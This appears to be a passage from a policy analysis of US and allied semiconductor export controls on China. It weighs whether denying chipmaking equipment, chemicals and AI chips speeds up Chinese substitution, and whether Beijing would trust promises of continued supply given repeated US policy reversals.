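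Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China should hold off on new rare-earth controls because they would wreck a truce it badly needs.

### Does cutting supply speed up substitution?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that passing the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology. ASML has a strong interest in saying so, but his claim is plausible. Toolmakers improve their machines using production data, which is hard to get because chip factories hesitate to run unproven machines. If Chinese factories can't buy foreign machines, domestic toolmakers gain customers and data. Foreign toolmakers also lose sales that help pay for their research.

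The usual reply is that China was already trying to become self-sufficient before Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. It founded the scanner maker SMEE in 2002 and set up its first national chip fund in 2014. In 2015 its *Made in China 2025* plan called for domestic producers to supply 70 percent of core components and materials by 2025.

Chinese investment grew after the main controls. The first national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan. The second raised 204 billion in October 2019, five months after the US added Huawei to its Entity List, and the third raised 344 billion in May 2024, nineteen months after the October 2022 rules. But the government was already committed to the industry and might have expanded its funds anyway.

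Chinese chipmakers also bought more equipment from domestic suppliers. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that local companies supplied less than a tenth of China's chipmaking equipment in 2021, 15 percent in 2023 and over a quarter in 2026. The share rose by an average of at least three points a year, with no obvious jump. The figures start a year before the October 2022 rules, so they give little evidence of the earlier trend.

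Company revenues don't show a clear jump either. Naura's grew by about 56 percent a year between 2020 and 2022 and by 43 percent a year over the next two. AMEC's growth slowed from 44 percent a year to 38 percent. But fast-growing companies usually slow down as they get bigger, and Naura added more revenue in yuan in the second period than in the first. Earlier sanctions on Huawei and SMIC may also have raised demand before October 2022.

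Chinese factories also rushed to buy foreign machines while they still could, which probably held back the domestic share. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that the number of DUV machines in these factories more than doubled after the end of 2023. The threat of controls can therefore increase purchases of foreign machines at first, even if controls later help domestic suppliers.

Export controls and Chinese policy together seem to speed up China's replacement of foreign chipmaking equipment. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, under an unpublished 50 percent rule. Officials usually reject plans that fall short, but they make exceptions for advanced production lines when China has no suitable machines. The rule applies even to types of machine that foreign companies can still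 sell to China, so it displaces foreign suppliers faster than export controls alone would. But a former Naura employee told Reuters that SMIC had given Chinese toolmakers little chance until American restrictions left it no choice.

Both pressures have limits in lithography. China imported 95 DUV machines in 2025, while the state-owned company Aishengna aims to build about 20 immersion scanners in 2027, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). Even if every planned scanner works, output would be about a fifth of those imports. A Chinese industry official told the state newspaper *Global Times* that domestic lithography would become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. That may well be true for older chips, but scanners good enough to expand 7-nanometre production will probably take until 2031 or later.

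Comparing types of equipment could give better evidence. If denial speeds up substitution, Chinese companies should gain market share fastest in equipment that foreign suppliers have stopped selling, after accounting for how hard each type is to make. Their share of 2025 purchases was over 40 percent for etching and deposition equipment, which American companies had partly stopped selling, but far lower for lithography equipment, which ASML still sold. Advanced measuring tools don't fit this pattern, because China remains weak at making them even though American companies can't sell them to its leading factories. With so few types to compare, technical difficulty could explain all the differences.

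A second test is what buyers do when supply returns. If they go back to foreign products, the earlier shift was mostly a response to the cut-off. The case of the H200, an Nvidia AI chip that Washington has let some Chinese companies buy, suggests otherwise. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, and that Beijing was restricting imports to encourage the use of domestic chips. An H200 has the same rated processing power as an H100, so the waiting chips had roughly two thirds of the processing power of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Beijing was willing to delay access to that much computing power to support its own chip industry.

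China has done something similar with a chipmaking chemical. *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that in September 2026, China required importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used to deposit thin films, to pay deposits of up to 99.2 percent. Japan, the leading producer of the ultrapure grade used for chips, was still willing to sell it. China called this an anti-dumping measure, but political anger at Japan may also have played a part.

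South Korea is the best evidence for ASML's side. Korean chipmakers did not go back to Japanese hydrogen fluoride when Japan lifted its controls. They had been content to rely on Japan before the controls, so the controls probably caused the switch, though they had much less effect on photoresist.

The evidence suggests that denying China a foreign product speeds up substitution when Chinese companies are already close to a working version. For inputs that are difficult to make, the speed of substitution depends on technical progress. China would probably continue its programme even without export denials, but its factories might buy fewer domestic machines if they were sure of foreign supply.

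The size of this effect determines how long suppliers can wait before a threat to cut off supply loses its force. Suppose China would need five years to replace an input if the cut-off came today, and it has a one-year stockpile. If continued supply halves the speed of China's work on a replacement, then after four years it would still need three more. A cut-off at that point would leave China without the input for two years once the stockpile ran out. If China works at full speed despite continued supply, it would need only one more year, which its stockpile would cover.

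### Would China believe a promise to keep supplying?

A threat to cut off supplies can enforce a limit only if the target expects to keep those supplies by complying. Otherwise, it has little reason to comply and a strong reason to stockpile. The strength of the deterrent is the loss from a cut-off multiplied by the difference between the chance of a cut-off if the target breaches the limit and the chance if it complies.

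In the earlier example, a 50 percent chance of a cut-off after a breach meant an expected loss of 450,000 H100e. If the state also sees a 30 percent chance of losing supply even when it complies, a breach raises its expected loss by only 180,000 H100e. Breaking a promise to supply a compliant state can therefore weaken the threat of a cut-off as much as failing to carry it out after a breach.

American policy on selling chips to China has changed often. Washington halted exports of Nvidia's weaker H20 chip in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). It also cut off China's access to chip design software for six weeks that year. In December 2025 Trump agreed to H200 sales, and in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing applications case by case, capping sales to China at half of what Nvidia sold to American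 customers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve sales faster.

The bureau approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data in Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules*, but deliveries were slow. In July, Kessler told Congress that H200 exports had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Beijing began to admit limited numbers of H200s in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026)).

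The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia said on 17 November it had stopped shipping licensed H200s and related chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. The announcement came a day after Washington tightened its rules on overseas data centres. Nvidia gave no reason for the halt, and there was no compute limit that China could have broken.

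The approvals make a promised reward more believable to Beijing because they show that Washington will sometimes restore a supply, but the reversals show that supply also depends on trade talks, scandals and who influences the president. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump has said that Nvidia might sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years. He has also said that he would be content to sell none. A Chinese planner would be reckless to build data centres assuming that either statement would hold.

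Congress may matter more than the president. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that Trump has less room to deliver what he promised. Republican Senator Tom Cotton said Congress would pass chip controls "one way or the other", according to Bloomberg's *Huang's Nvidia comeback won't end 'malicious' US pressure, China warns* (2026). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Bloomberg that Beijing cares most about whether Washington changes the restrictions themselves.

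Allies can't fully solve this problem. Japan could promise a steady supply of photoresist and could probably keep that promise. The Netherlands could promise to service scanners, but Washington could overrule it through the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR). If Congress passed the MATCH Act, it would be easier to threaten a Dutch cut-off but harder for China to trust a Dutch promise of supply.

A law could make the promise firmer by guaranteeing licences for a fixed period unless inspectors reported a breach. Congress could still repeal the law, but that would take longer than sending suppliers a letter. Suppliers could also let China hold a larger reserve as insurance against a cut-off in bad faith, but the reserve would also protect China if it cheated. An extra nine months of spare laser chambers, for example, would shorten the enforcement window by nine months.
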